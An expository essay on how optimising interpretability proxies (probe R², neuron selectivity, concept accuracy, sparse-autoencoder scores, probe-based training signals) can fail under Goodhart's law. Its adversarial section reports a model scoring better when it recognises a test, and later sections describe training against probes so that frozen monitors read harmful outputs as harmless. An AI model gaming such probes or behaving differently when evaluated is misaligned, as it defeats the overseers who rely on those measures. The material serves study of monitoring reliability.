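Without a direct test of understanding, a developer who trains for readable structure has to rely on a proxy for interpretability, and optimising a proxy can make it less informative. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can weaken the relationship between a proxy and its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Here the goal is transparency, and the proxy is linear decodability, measured for instance by the average R² of linear probes for a list of concepts.

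### Regressional: choosing the highest score

Suppose a developer trains many networks that differ only in their random seed and keeps the one with the best probe score. The score M is the network's true interpretability G plus some noise N:

M = G + N

If G and N are independent and normal, both with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected interpretability of a network that scores m is

E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(N)) = m/2

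The developer therefore gets half of the apparent gain. The highest score among 100 networks is about 3.5 on average, of which 1.8 is interpretability and the rest is luck. Choosing by G itself would give 2.5, but the proxy is still far better than choosing at random, which would give 0 on average.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score, as the easiest kind of Goodhart's law to beat, because we can use Bayes's rule to calculate how much to discount each score. The discount can change which network we choose when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose that interpretability and the noise in its measurement are normally distributed, and that interpretability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across networks. A network that scores 3 with a noise variance of 1 then has an expected interpretability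 of 1.5, while one that scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25 has an expected interpretability of 1.6 and is the better choice.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this is just the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure, and that Goodhart's law should be about things going unexpectedly wrong. The objection is fair when the noise is normally distributed, because a higher score then always means higher expected interpretability. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result depends on how often the proxy and the goal differ extremely. If extreme differences are common enough, optimising the proxy too far can become useless for the goal (which they call the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form).

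For example, suppose that N is 10 for one network in a thousand and 0 for all the others. The variance of N is then only about 0.1. If N were normally distributed with the same variance, a network that scored 10 would have an expected interpretability of about 9. With the rare outliers, its expected interpretability is about 0, because almost every network that scores 10 has an N of 10.

### Extremal: leaving the usual range

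A proxy can also follow its goal closely in ordinary networks and stop doing so at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions of this. In one, the proxy is a simplification that leaves out effects too small to notice in the usual range. Suppose that giving a concept its own direction adds 1 to a network's interpretability, but that every pair of directions interferes slightly, at a cost of 0.01. With n such concepts, the total is

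G = n − n(n − 1)/200

With 10 concepts, G is 9.55, so the number of concepts is a nearly exact estimate of G. G reaches its maximum of 50.5 with 100 concepts and falls back to 0 with 201. A developer who had only studied networks with up to 10 concepts would have no reason to stop adding concepts at 100.

In the other version, the relationship between the measure and interpretability changes beyond some point. This may happen to probe scores as a layer gets wider. In a narrow network, a high score suggests that training has arranged the activations to make the concept readable. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, however, an untrained network already had an R² of about 1 at a width of roughly 100. If a developer widens a layer until the probes succeed, their success may no longer be evidence of what the network has learned.

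Discounting the scores doesn't solve either problem, because the discount is based on the same ordinary networks. The developer has to check the proxy again against a more direct test of understanding at the new, higher scores.

### Causal: an unused copy of the answer

Unlike choosing among finished networks, adding a training penalty changes the network, which can break the link between the proxy and interpretability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with a reward model, a network trained to predict how highly people will rate an answer. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer. If the reward model learns to use length as a sign of quality, optimising for its score produces longer answers that are no more informative.

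Something similar can happen with linear decodability. In ordinary networks, a concept may be decodable because the network computes it for later use. A penalty that rewards decodability doesn't require any such use. Suppose that a network has to output the XOR of x1 and x2, that its activation at one layer is (x1, x2), and that the next block computes XOR from it with two nonlinear units. The task loss is 0, but so is the R² of a linear probe for XOR on the activation. The developer now adds the penalty λ(1 − R²), which makes the total loss λ. An earlier block can reduce the loss to 0 by computing XOR with two nonlinear units of its own and storing the result in a third coordinate, c. The next block then computes

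output = relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1) + w·c

where the first two terms are the old calculation and the outgoing weight w is 0.

| Old activation | New activation | Output | Output after ablating c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

R² has risen from 0 to 1, but the network still gets its answer from the old calculation, and ablating c does not change its output. A researcher who concluded from the probe that the network computes XOR would be right, but would look for the computation in the wrong place. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure metric manipulation, and give the example of a teacher who changes students' test scores without improving their learning.

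If the developer adds the penalty to a network that already performs the task perfectly, training does not make the network start using c. With a squared-error task loss, the gradient for w is the average of 2·(output − XOR)·c. This is 0 because the output is already correct, so w stays at 0.

Other pressures in training, such as weight decay, can lead the network to use the copy, but the probe score is 1 whether or not it does. Suppose the output is a times the result of the old calculation plus w·c. Every choice with a + w = 1 performs the task perfectly. If weight decay penalises a² + w², the best of these choices is a = w = 0.5, and ablating c then lowers the output from 1 to 0.5 whenever XOR is 1.

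Rewarding the effect of ablation instead wouldn't fully solve the problem. A network could store a second copy, c′, and output the old result plus c − c′. In the intact network the two copies cancel, so the answer still comes from the old calculation. But ablating c alone makes the output 0 for every input, as if the network depended entirely on c.

### Adversarial: someone else responds to the measure

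In the adversarial kind, another party with different goals responds to the choice of proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly apocryphal story in which British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Suppose a regulator approved only models in which linear probes could read a list of safety-related concepts. A company could get its model approved by adding idle copies such as c. Its engineers might do this without intending to deceive anyone, if they had just been told to raise the score.

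The party manipulating the measure could also be the model itself. In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its experiments too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but considered it plausible that later systems could. A related problem has already appeared in measures of behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic found a misalignment rate of 0 per cent when they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose to about 8 per cent when they subtracted a direction for awareness of being evaluated from its activations. The model's score therefore depended on recognising the test, though this doesn't show that the model meant to mislead anyone. Training a model directly on probe scores raises the same concern about its activations.

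### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, report an attempt at Anthropic to make neurons easier to interpret. They wanted each MLP neuron to respond to one thing instead of several unrelated ones, so they changed the nonlinear function in the MLP blocks. Their softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share:

SoLU(x)_i = x_i · exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

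Suppose a block has eight neurons. If a feature has strength 4 on one neuron and 0 on the rest, SoLU reduces its strength to about 3.5. If the feature instead has strength 2 on each of four neurons, its vector also has length 4, but SoLU reduces that length to about 0.9. SoLU therefore favours features that line up with single neurons.

SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. When Elhage and colleagues added layer normalisation after it, the models performed about as well as ordinary ones, up to 50 billion parameters.

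"Softmax Linear Units" compared 60 neurons from each SoLU model with 60 from an ordinary model of the same size, at five sizes. The evaluators, who were some of the paper's authors, didn't know which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron reading texts that activated it strongly, and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60 per cent of neurons were interpretable with SoLU and about 35 per cent without. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 42 and 33 per cent. The gain in the smaller models is too large to be chance, but with 60 neurons per model, the 9-point gap in the 64-layer models is only about one standard error.

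The normalisation that restored performance may also have let other features escape notice. Layer normalisation rescales every vector to a standard size, so in the example with eight neurons, the feature spread over four of them ends up as long as the one on a single neuron. The denominator of the softmax cancels out completely:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x·exp(x))

where LN is layer normalisation and x·exp(x) multiplies each entry by its own exponential. Dividing by the denominator therefore has no effect on the model's output. It does change the activations before normalisation, and those are the ones the evaluators saw.

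One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Far more of the weak activations came from unrelated text after normalisation than before. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result fits the idea that features spread over many neurons survive as small activations.

This is mostly a causal failure. SoLU directly affects how large activations are, and the evaluators judged neurons by their largest activations. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning in general. They later added a warning that they had become more pessimistic about the measure, because further experiments made them doubt this, at least when strong activations are optimised.

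They still consider SoLU an improvement because it helped them understand neurons they had failed to understand before, especially in the first MLP layer. In a one-layer model, for example, they found a neuron that responds to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. Apart from normalisation, the neuron affects the output scores linearly, so they could check their interpretation against its effects. The neuron raised the probability of the mixed-case strings typical of base64 and lowered that of common English words. This check is better evidence of understanding than the share of neurons that look interpretable, although it comes from exploration rather than a controlled comparison.

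*interpretability isn't free* takes the hidden features as a hint that part of the interpretability problem may be insoluble. The drop in performance without normalisation suggests that the model needed those features. But results from one activation function can't show that every interpretable design loses performance. A newer design replaces the MLP blocks with linear neurons, only a few of which are active at a time. It improved language modelling at equal compute, and in a small case study researchers could interpret its circuits without training a second network. They haven't shown that this holds for large models.

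### Neurons that respond to one class

Class selectivity is an older proxy from image classification. A neuron is selective if it responds much more to one class of images than to the rest, and researchers have often described what a network does by pointing to such neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need them by rewarding or penalising selectivity in training. They measured it as

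SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) For example, a neuron that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The training loss was

L = L_task − α · (average SI)

so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. They trained 20 networks for each setting. The table gives results for ResNet18, a convolutional network, on the image collection Tiny ImageNet.

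| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as at α = 0 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6 |
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6 |
| 5 | Higher than at α = 0 | About 25 |

Moderately reducing selectivity improved accuracy, and even the smallest reward for selectivity lowered accuracy. On CIFAR10, a simpler collection of images, another network could lose nearly all of its selectivity with a drop in accuracy of about 2 per cent.

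Selectivity might have moved to other directions in the networks instead of being lost. For example, if two neurons have the activations (2, 1) for cats and (1, 2) for dogs, each neuron has a selectivity of only 1/3, but the combination (2·first − second)/3 is perfectly selective, because it is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the linear combinations with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they stayed about equally selective at every penalty. In the other layers, then, the selectivity had not simply moved to other linear combinations.

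Leavitt and Morcos measured accuracy, not understanding, so their results don't show that training for interpretability made networks harder to interpret. But they suggest that selectivity is a poor guide to what a network needs to perform well. The drop in accuracy when α is positive resembles an extremal failure, because selective neurons are common in networks that perform well, but raising selectivity above its usual level harms performance. The measure is also crude, because a neuron that carries some information about many classes has a low score.

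*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) partly defends these neurons. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply in the first few rounds of training and then fell. Ablating selective neurons in those layers did much more damage during this early phase than later. The paper concludes that they help a network to learn and are largely a leftover afterwards. This is compatible with the earlier results, because the networks that Leavitt and Morcos trained against selectivity still learned, so selective neurons may help without being necessary. Leavitt and Morcos caution that they tested only convolutional networks on image classification.

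### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "whiskers" and "tail", and then predicts the answer, such as "cat", from those concepts alone. The concepts may still fail to explain a prediction, because their values can carry more information than their names suggest. Researchers call this concept leakage.

For example, suppose the task is to predict the XOR of the two concepts, x1 and x2, and the final step is a linear classifier. No linear classifier can succeed if the concept values are exactly 0 or 1. But a value counts as correct if it is on the right side of 0.5, so the exact value can carry other information.

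| x1 | x2 | Concept values | Values after rounding | Sum of concept values | Prediction (1 if the sum is above 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0.4) | (1, 0) | 1.4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | (0.4, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | (1, 1) | 1.2 | 0 |

Every prediction is correct, and so is every concept after rounding. But the predictions depend on the differences between 0.4 and 0 and between 0.6 and 1, which have nothing to do with what the concepts mean. Replacing the concept values with the true ones makes three of the four predictions wrong. Concept accuracy has failed as a proxy in the causal way, because training on the task changes the concept values in a way that the accuracy score ignores. A concept loss that prefers 0 to 0.4 discourages this leakage, but the task loss encourages it. Rounding the values before the final step prevents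 it, but the linear classifier then fails at XOR.

Many designs avoid the loss of accuracy by adding a sidechannel, a route by which information can reach the answer without passing through the named concepts. (The unnamed concepts and the remainder in Steerling have a similar role.) Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much such models depend on it. If x is the input, c the concepts, z the content of the sidechannel and y the answer, the model normally computes

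p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x)·p(z | x)·p(y | c, z)

where the sum covers all values of c and z. To switch the sidechannel off, they replace p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that doesn't depend on the input. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the model predicts the same answer either way. If 600 of 1,000 predictions stay the same, the score is 0.6. (Debot and Marra state that 1,000 examples determine the score to within 2 points with 95 per cent confidence, but the inequality they use gives about 4.)

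Several designs were tested on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and on adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on their sidechannels, even when the named concepts were sufficient for the task and the final step could have used them. Having a concept layer was therefore a poor indication that the concepts determined the prediction. This is another causal failure, because the sidechannel lets a model learn the task without relying on the concepts.

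Debot and Marra then added a penalty for differences between the predictions with and without the sidechannel. Its effect on accuracy depended on the task and the design. When a model with a linear final step had to predict whether a celebrity was young, the penalty lowered the best accuracy only from 84.94 to 84.75 per cent. The largest weights also moved from unnamed neurons to concepts such as grey hair. On the digit task, linear models could be accurate or independent of the sidechannel, but not both, although the digits contain all the necessary information. As with XOR, a linear step can't combine the concepts in the required way, so the sidechannel has to supply the combinations.

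Defenders of sidechannels can reply that no list of concepts is complete, and that a known route for whatever the list misses is better than a loss of accuracy. The new score strengthens this reply, because developers can now measure how much the model's behaviour depends on that route and decide how much is acceptable. But the score is also a proxy, and it can fail once a developer trains for it. The leaking model in the XOR table has no sidechannel, so it would score a perfect 1. A penalty on the sidechannel could therefore push information into the concept values. Debot and Marra assume that developers take separate measures against leakage. A useful check is to replace the predicted concepts with the true ones. In their experiments, models trained with the penalty responded better to such corrections. The leaking XOR model gets worse when its concepts are corrected.

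### Training a model to suit its own sparse autoencoders

Instead of naming concepts in advance, a developer can train a model so that sparse autoencoders describe its activations more easily. In a small experiment, researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with four layers on the works of Shakespeare, one character at a time. They placed a sparse autoencoder at each of five points, before and after every block, and added its losses to the model's own:

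L = L_task + average over the five points of (λ·L_rec/‖X‖ + L_sparse)

L_rec is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, L_sparse is its sparsity penalty, and ‖X‖ is the size of the activations. Without the division by ‖X‖, the model could have reduced the reconstruction error by shrinking its activations. If the error is a squared distance, as is usual in sparse autoencoders, halving every activation cuts it to a quarter. The error divided by ‖X‖ still falls by half, so the division weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it.

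After training, the researchers discarded these autoencoders and fitted new ones to the model. They measured how many dictionary entries were active at once, and how much the model's loss rose when the reconstructed activations replaced the originals. Across ten pairs of models, training with the extra terms usually improved the trade-off between these measures, though less reliably at the third layer. Models trained with the extra terms also had slightly lower loss when using their original activations, possibly because the terms reduced overfitting to a small dataset.

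The results from the new autoencoders show that the activations themselves had become easier to describe with few entries, and that the model and the original autoencoders had not merely adapted to each other. When the researchers replaced the activations at every layer at once, the regularised models also lost less accuracy in predicting text, which matters for tracing circuits.

But an activation can take fewer entries to describe without being easier to understand. Suppose an activation for a red, round object uses one entry for "red" and another for "round". If the model gives the combination its own direction, a single entry for "red and round" can replace both. The number of active entries falls from two to one with no loss of accuracy, but a person has to learn a separate entry for each combination. The researchers acknowledged that a model could improve its scores by merging features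 in this way. They saw no sign of it when they worked with the features, but they didn't test for it systematically.

This case does not demonstrate a divergence, because nobody measured how well people understood the models. If the merging occurred, it would be a causal failure, since training would have changed the activations to improve the score. The result also comes from a model whose activations have only 64 dimensions, and training autoencoders alongside a large model would take a lot of compute.

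### Sparsity as a stand-in for useful features

Researchers have mostly judged sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error and sparsity, but these scores are only loosely related to meaning. For example, a common sparsity penalty is the sum of the entries' strengths. This penalty is 1 whether a concept has one entry with strength 1 or is split between two entries with strength 0.5 each, although in the second case a researcher has to notice that the two entries belong together.

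In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that it is easy to optimise these scores without understanding networks any better, so they tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, for example on whether a headline appeared on a front page, and trained probes on activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B. The sparse probes used only the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression on the activations.

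Their main test simulates a researcher who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They compared the researcher's final AUROC with and without sparse probes among the methods. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding sparse probes slightly lowered average performance.

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the test with as few as two training examples, and with classes as unequal as 5 to 95 per cent. Sparse probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting, although they should have an advantage when data are poor, because a dictionary of meaningful entries leaves the probe less to learn. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they also gave no benefit when up to half the training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training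 texts, for example in language.

Some of the chosen entries were irrelevant to the task. In a probe for the phrase "living room", one entry responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to materials for scientific experiments. On texts in other languages, using only the most relevant of eight entries raised the AUROC by 0.024. Probes also worked better with dictionaries that allowed more entries to be active at once, so the sparsest dictionaries were not the most useful. Dictionary size made little difference.

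This is evidence that good scores for sparsity and reconstruction don't guarantee useful features. The study didn't track usefulness as the scores improved, so it doesn't show that optimising them made the features worse. The scores may be related to usefulness, but too weakly for the best-scoring dictionaries to beat simple methods. Such a regressional divergence would be enough to explain the results. The preference for less sparse dictionaries suggests that too much sparsity also makes features less useful, as in an extremal divergence.

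Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that probing is the wrong test, because training a probe requires a known concept and labelled examples, while the main attraction of a sparse autoencoder is that it can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues partly address this by using the dictionary entries to look for misleading patterns and errors in the datasets. This exposed such problems, but simple methods without autoencoders achieved similar results. They accept that sparse autoencoders may be useful for other tasks, and cite work in which dictionary entries helped researchers find and remove bias from a classifier.

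## Using probe scores as a training signal

Developers can use a probe score as a proxy for good behaviour as well as for interpretability. If a linear probe can detect toxic or dishonest answers from a model's activations, a developer can train the model to lower the probe's score, hoping that its answers improve. This may help with problems that a reader of the answer would miss, such as a lie that sounds true. But the score may fall without the model's behaviour changing, and the probe may also stop working as a monitor, so the developer might not find out that the training had failed.

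### Loss terms, rewards and rankings

Let the probe's score be s(h) = w·h + b, with high scores for unwanted behaviour. The most direct way to use it is as a term in the loss:

L = L_task + λ·s(h)

By the chain rule, the gradient of s(h) with respect to the model's weights θ is wᵀ(∂h/∂θ), so training changes the weights to move the activation against w. As in the earlier steering example, this lowers the score directly, so the penalty falls whether or not the model's output changes.

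A developer can instead use the score as a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer y to a prompt x and receives a reward R, which here is higher when the probe's score is lower. Standard methods change the weights in the direction

average of R·∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. R is only a number in this formula, so no gradient passes through the probe. Suppose the model writes two answers to a question and they earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.3. If the developer subtracts the average of 0.6, training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. The activations also change, but nothing pushes them directly against w.

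The developer also has to choose which model's activations the probe reads. If the probe reads a model whose weights never change, a given answer always gets the same score, however much the model being trained changes. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), probes on a fixed judge model estimate the probability that an answer meets each criterion in a rubric, and these probabilities provide the reward. Fitting and tuning the reward probe required labelling only 500 answers, which cost about $2.43.

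The third option is to use the probe to rank answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the developer marks the one with the best probe score as preferred (y⁺) and the one with the worst as rejected (y⁻). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then minimises

−log σ( β·[ log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

where π₀ is the model before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss with β = 0.1 falls to 0.63. The probe doesn't appear in the formula, because it only decides which answer is which. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses probes on pretrained models to label data for this kind of training.

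### Training with toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested probe scores both as a ranking and as a loss term on Gemma-3-1B, a small language model without safety training. They asked the model to respond to toxic online comments and labelled its responses with a text classifier. They fitted each probe on 500 responses, using one layer's activations, averaged over the words of each response.

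The model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments and was then trained with DPO to prefer the response with the lowest probe score to the one with the highest. In a comparison run, the pairs were chosen using the text classifier instead. Wehner and Fritz then measured how well three kinds of probe detected toxicity in the trained model: the probes used in training, held-out probes (fitted before training but not used in it), and probes refitted to the trained model's activations.

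| Pairs chosen by | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of the responses were toxic, so all three versions reduced toxicity. The classifier did slightly better, but the evaluation used only 100 comments, which gives each rate a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points. The test also favoured the classifier, because the same classifier judged the final responses.

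The AUROC results are more surprising. Toxicity was easier to detect after training with probes than after training with the classifier, although we might expect training on a probe to make it less reliable. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training encourages the model to keep the features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses. This is possible, but the DPO loss contains only the texts and their ranking in both cases, so training with probes doesn't expose the model to the probe's direction any more directly than training with the classifier does. If the explanation is right, the effect must come from the choice of pairs, which differ most along that direction when they are chosen using the probe.

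The low scores after classifier training may also be partly noise. Refitting a probe can produce the same direction as the held-out probe, so with enough data the refitted probe should do at least as well, but it scored 0.770 and the held-out probe scored 0.866. Wehner and Fritz ran each version with one random seed and warn that the results are noisy. They also can't tell whether training removed the model's toxic reasoning or only kept it out of the responses.

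Using the probe as a loss term worked less well. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments, as a developer might when training on unfiltered social media text, and added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of toxic responses from 0.22 to 0.38. With either one or ten probes in the loss, it rose to 0.35. In a preliminary comparison, they tried four values of λ from 1 to 1,000 and three ways of combining ten probes. The rates ranged from 0.32 to 0.42, compared with 0.40 without a probe, and a larger λ did not consistently help.

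The two parts of this loss conflicted, because one trained the model to reproduce toxic comments and the other penalised the activations that accompanied them. The model could reduce both parts by changing how it represented the comments. There is slight evidence that it did, since the AUROC of the single training probe was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning. Toxicity was still linearly decodable, as a refitted probe reached 0.973.

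### Frozen and updated probes

A probe that stays frozen during training may become outdated as the model's activations change. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests whether updating the probe along the way solves this. Its loss contains no examples of good answers to harmful requests, so the probes provide the only signal about safety:

L = average over tokens of Σ_k max(0, 1 + z_k(h)) + β·KL(p₀ ‖ p)

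Here h is the activation at one token of the model's answer, and z_k is the score of probe k, which is positive if the probe detects the unwanted property. A token adds nothing to the loss once all its scores are −1 or lower. With a single probe and three tokens that score 1, −0.5 and −2, the losses are 2, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.83.

The KL term, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions p have moved from the original predictions p₀. If the original model gave two possible next words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the trained model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.19. The researchers set β to 4 or 16, depending on the model, so even a modest change could result in a large penalty. They calculated this term only on ordinary, harmless exchanges, so it protects the model's general abilities without directly limiting how the model responds to harmful requests.

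They tested harmfulness on Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its refusal direction, both of which readily comply with harmful requests. They fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from an existing dataset, then trained each model for 50 steps on its own answers to other prompts. Some runs used a single linear probe, while others used 16 nonlinear probes at once and counted a token as harmful if any of them detected harm.

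With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Harmfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially, while the selected models kept at least 95 per cent of their original performance on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following.

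The frozen probes failed because activations for harmful and harmless answers shifted together. Suppose a probe gives harmful answers a score of 2 and harmless ones a score of −2, and training lowers every score by 4. The harmful answers now score −2 and the harmless ones −6, so the loss is zero and the probe classifies everything as harmless. The two groups are still 4 apart, so the probe's AUROC is unchanged, and moving the threshold from 0 to −4 separates them again.

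Updating the probe during training makes this correction. After each change to the model, the researchers ran the same labelled texts through it again and adjusted the probe to separate them. In the example, this adds 4 to b, so a harmful answer scores 2 again and has a loss of 3. A shift that affects all texts equally therefore does not lower the loss. The loss falls only if the model's answers produce activations that resemble those for the harmless texts, and writing harmless answers is one way to do that. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

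The updated probes also changed direction by up to about 90 degrees. Some of this rotation may come from the fitting, since many directions can separate the same two groups. Wehner and Fritz found an average cosine of 0.25, or an angle of about 75 degrees, between probes fitted to different samples from one unchanged model. Discarding the probe after each step and fitting a new one worked about as well as adjusting the old one, so a probe seems to work as long as it fits the model's current activations.

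In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, on examples of instructed deception. They then tested whether its answers under pressure contradicted its stated beliefs. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe, 0.70 with a set of nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear ones. The test had only 100 prompts, and the researchers chose the best point in training by its score on those same prompts. Luck therefore probably accounts for part of the gain, but the largest rise, 28 points, is too big to be mostly luck. In one example, the original model argued, as requested, that *Tyrannosaurus rex* was a hoax, while the trained model objected that the animal was real.

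### Reinterpreting requests instead of refusing them

The models trained to be harmless rarely refused requests. Explicit refusals made up at most 1 per cent of the responses from the selected models with updated probes. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, and many were garbled, especially those from Mistral.

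The loss allows all of these because it penalises activations that look harmful but doesn't otherwise specify what a good response is. A recipe and a string of nonsense can both satisfy it, and the KL term doesn't require responses to harmful prompts to be coherent. The low harmfulness scores are real, but a person whose legitimate question the model mistook for harmful could get a confusing answer instead of a clear refusal. By contrast, responses stayed coherent and relevant after the honesty training.

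Rarely refusing may also protect a model against attacks that ablate its refusal direction. Ablating this direction in the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct model raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76. The same procedure changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by between −0.03 and +0.07. This suggests that their safer behaviour doesn't depend on a single refusal direction, although an attack designed specifically for these models might work better.

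Training with updated probes compares mostly favourably with DPO, an ordinary form of preference training. When labelled data were scarce, the probes made Mistral less harmful than DPO did for the same general performance. With 5,000 pairs of answers, the two methods were about equal. On Llama, each method protected better than the other against one of the two kinds of attack that the researchers tried.

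### What refitted probes detect

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to test whether the models could still be monitored. The table gives the highest AUROC for harmfulness at any layer. "New at each step" refers to probes fitted from scratch after every change to the model.

| Model and probes used in training | Before training | After frozen probes | After updated probes | After new probes at each step |
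|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Llama, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Harmfulness stayed about as decodable as before in every case. For honesty, refitted probes scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. The results contradict the claim that training on probes always destroys the information that probes need.

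The results also show that a developer can't judge from a refitted probe's score alone whether training has changed a model's behaviour as intended. The Llama model kept complying with harmful requests after training with frozen probes and mostly stopped after training with updated ones, but a new linear probe had an AUROC of 0.90 in both cases.

The labelled answers in this test came from existing datasets, not from the trained models. The probes therefore show that a trained model's activations still distinguish harmful from harmless text it processes. A developer also needs to know whether a probe would detect harmful output from the trained model, especially if that output is disguised. In one mildly encouraging example, a refitted probe gave its highest scores on the trained Llama model's recipe to the word "bomb". This shows that the model's activations still reflect the word's harmful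 associations, but also that a monitor may flag a harmless answer.

Detection was less reliable on some other texts. On the prompts where honesty had improved, a linear probe fitted to the deception dataset was a weak lie detector even before training, with an AUROC of 0.73. After training, its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.69 to 0.72.

### Rewards for correcting hallucinations

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, has used probes as rewards against hallucination, which is the tendency of language models to make false claims with confidence. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, wanted a cheap substitute for a large model that checks each claim with a web search. They used probes for four tasks, in two stages, on the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-12B-IT:

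1. While the model answers a question, one probe finds the factual claims and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. The model gets a chance to keep, retract or correct each suspicious claim. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections.

These probes use attention to combine information from several words, so they are more complex than the linear probes described earlier. The large model with web search supplied the labels for fitting them. Scoring a correction with the fitted probes cost about a ninetieth as much as checking it with web search.

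During training, the reward probes read the activations of the original model, which stays fixed, as it processes the trained model's text. If the trained model rewrites a false claim, changes in its activations can affect the score only by changing the text. This avoids the shift that made frozen probes fail in the harmfulness experiments. The trained model could still write text that misleads the original model.

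Prasad and colleagues also multiply the probe's score by scores for legibility and staying on topic. A correction that gets 0.8 from the probe and 1 for legibility receives a reward of 0.8 if its topic score is 1, but 0 if its topic score is 0. A developer could use similar factors to discourage the disrupted text that the harmfulness training produced.

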